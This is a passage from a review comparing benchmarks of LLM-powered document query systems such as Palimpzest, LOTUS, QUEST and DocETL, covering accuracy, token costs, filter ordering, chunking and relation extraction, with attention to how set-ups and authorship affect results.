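| UQE | 0.41 (0.8) | 0.34 (29) | 0.53 (5.4) | 0.37 (7.1) | 0.29 (79) | 0.17 (9.3) |

The seventh system, Evaporate, has a model write extraction code from a few documents and then runs the code on the rest. It was by far the cheapest but never scored above 0.23. ZenDB and UQE have no public code, so Deng and colleagues rebuilt both from the published descriptions, and those two rows may understate how well the original systems perform.

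Palimpzest and LOTUS, which give the model the whole document, clearly lead on the art collection and the computer science papers. Some questions there are about images, which DocETL, QUEST and ZenDB can't process. On the four text-only collections, the average scores are much closer, at 0.46 for Palimpzest, 0.45 for LOTUS, and 0.43 for both QUEST and DocETL.

Deng and colleagues write that processing whole documents uses about five times as many tokens as selecting passages. That is true of the financial reports, where Palimpzest used 176,000 tokens and QUEST used 33,000. On the court cases, Palimpzest used only 1.4 times as many tokens as QUEST, and fewer than ZenDB.

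QUEST did best on the healthcare pages, where it was also the cheapest. It uses short summaries to discard irrelevant documents, then gives the model only the relevant passages from the rest. The *QUEST* paper reported F1 gains of 10 to 27% over rival systems, but in Bench-U the system trails Palimpzest on five of six collections. Many of the same people published both results, which makes the less favorable one easier to believe.

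### Where rewriting helped

DocETL, which rewrites an instruction into several smaller steps, came first only on the basketball pages, where it beat Palimpzest by 0.01 but used six times as many tokens. On the financial reports, it scored 0.10 lower than Palimpzest and used nearly three times as many tokens.

According to the 2025 preprint, DocETL did poorly on long documents because it always chose a plan that splits the document into chunks, extracts candidate answers from each and then combines them. Irrelevant chunks produced wrong candidates. This suggests that splitting works better for questions with many answers than for questions with one. For the journalist's list of incidents, the results from different chunks can mostly be added together. But a company has only one net profit for the year, so the final step has to pick one of several candidates, often without the surrounding text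 that would identify the right one.

DocETL's token counts include the tokens it used to try out plans while optimizing. This happens only once, but it substantially raises the count per document in a collection of 100. Even the healthcare test probably used far fewer than the collection's 100,000 documents, because at the reported 176 seconds per document, one query over all of them would take more than 200 days if DocETL processed them one after another. Bench-U tested only the original DocETL, not MOAR.

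A simpler kind of splitting seems to help with filters. LOTUS asks the model whether a document meets the condition, while Palimpzest has the model extract the value and then checks the condition. Deng and colleagues credit the extraction step for Palimpzest's lead over LOTUS, but the lead is only 0.01 or 0.02 on every collection, and the two systems differ in other ways.

### Ordering filters and choosing passages

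Other experiments test ways to save money. When a query has several filters, a document that fails one can skip the rest, so the order of the filters affects the cost. Suppose filter A reads 2,000 tokens and passes 20% of documents, while filter B reads 10,000 tokens and passes 10%. Running A first averages 2,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 4,000 tokens per document. Running B first averages 10,200, even though B rejects more documents. Palimpzest's rule would start with B because it uses only the share that passes. ZenDB also uses the average cost, and QUEST estimates the cost separately for each document. In tests on the basketball pages, QUEST's method was the cheapest.

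The shortcuts for joins and totals saved money but lost accuracy. One join method extracts the names from one table and uses a similarity search to find matching documents for the other, but the search discards some real matches. One shortcut for totals clusters similar passages and treats each cluster as one group, and its errors were large.

Using several models worked well on easy material. LOTUS's cascade, which tries a cheap model first, met its accuracy target for less money on the art collection. On the court cases, it cost more than using GPT-4.1-mini throughout, because nearly every question went to GPT-4.1-mini after the cheap model had tried it.

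Deng and colleagues compared ways of cutting documents into chunks by changing that step inside QUEST. Chunks of a fixed 512 tokens did worst, since they can split sentences. Chunks that group sentences with similar meaning did best, but that is QUEST's own method and the rest of the system may suit it. No experiment tests the query interface separately. The researchers translated every query into each system's language themselves, so the scores don't measure how well an ordinary user would manage with SQL or Python.

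### Doc2DB-Bench: records and the links between them

Bench-U scores the final answer to a query, which doesn't show whether an error was in a record or in the connection between two records. Doc2DB-Bench, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues published in *Beyond Tables* in August 2026, scores the two kinds of error separately. A system reads a document, about 43,000 tokens long on average, and has to fill a whole database from it. The database has entity tables, with one row per thing, such as a company, and relation tables, with one row per link, such as one company's stake in another.

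The benchmark has 203 documents, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from existing databases, so the correct rows are known. A checking step tried to rebuild each database from its document and sent the document back for rewriting if that failed. This step catches missing facts but may also remove documents that are hard for models. The scores are a form of value F1, out of 100.

| System | Entities | Relations |
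|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.1 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 50.7 |
| DocETL with GPT-5.4 | 74.9 | 41.5 |
| LlamaExtract | 56.6 | 47.4 |

Relations score lower than entities even though the test supplies the correct entity tables, so missing companies or misspelled names can't be the cause. In real use, errors in the entity tables would add to the errors in relations.

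A link is harder to extract because the document may never state it in one place. If one page says that Alice leads the Mobile Team and another that the Mobile Team manages Project X, the model has to combine them to link Alice to the project. A phrase such as "all managers except Bob" creates many links and rules one out. Both ends of a link also have to be right, so a model that identifies each end correctly 90% of the time gets about 81% of links right. Among 20 companies there are 380 possible ownership links, and the model has to leave out nearly all of them. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, had a precision of 80.1 and a recall of 69.6 on relations, so it missed more links than it wrongly added.

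DocETL scored lower than a plain call to the same GPT-5.4 model, by 5 points on entities and 31 on relations. On the legal contracts, LOTUS scored about 0.16 lower because of how a rival team set it up, and a similar effect may have lowered DocETL's scores here.

### Do other comparisons agree?

Lao and colleagues tested LOTUS, Palimpzest, ThalamusDB and Google's BigQuery on 55 queries over text, images and sound. Their group includes developers of Palimpzest and ThalamusDB as well as Google employees, but nobody from the LOTUS paper. LOTUS still had the highest average quality, 0.73, with Palimpzest at 0.72.

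They agree with Bench-U about joins. Joins generally scored lower than filters, and LOTUS's joins, which use similarity search, were cheaper than Palimpzest's pair-by-pair joins ($2.74 against $3.29 per query) but less accurate (0.61 against 0.70). They seem to disagree with Bench-U about filters, where LOTUS scored 0.90 and Palimpzest 0.78, but mostly because of two queries about wildlife photographs on which LOTUS scored 1 and every other system scored 0. Without those two queries, the gap is roughly 0.02.

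The ranking in *Structure then Query* (2026) is nearly the reverse of Bench-U's. The paper's own system averages 0.87, followed by QUEST at 0.80, LOTUS at 0.73 and Palimpzest at 0.70. On legal cases, QUEST scores 0.71 and Palimpzest 0.49, whereas in Bench-U QUEST scores 0.45 and Palimpzest 0.52. The questions and set-ups differ, but a reversal this large means that neither ranking is safe to apply to a new collection.

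### Queries written from templates

Bench-U's low scores partly reflect the small model used in its tests. When Deng and colleagues tried five models inside QUEST on a few legal queries, the full GPT-4.1 did best and GPT-4.1-mini came fourth. In *SEMA-SQL* (2026), LOTUS reached 80.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Palimpzest reached 77.5% with Gemini 3, though on different questions.

A program generated the queries from templates by picking fields, comparisons and values at random, and experts then kept the ones that made sense. The queries cover many combinations of operators, but they didn't come from people who needed the answers. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark underrepresents open-ended questions and summaries, and they don't present it as a universal ranking.

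Analysts usually also have to decide what to ask, and they reuse one question's result in another. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 58 questions in three business briefs and let them plan the work. The best agent scored 0.82. Of the points the agents lost, 51.5% involved misread requirements and 29% came from questions that failed because they reused another question's result. Wrong output from the document-reading operators accounted for 2.5%. Snowflake owns those operators and employs most of the researchers, so the researchers had some reason to find the fault elsewhere. The data is also synthetic and may be easier to read than a scanned police file.
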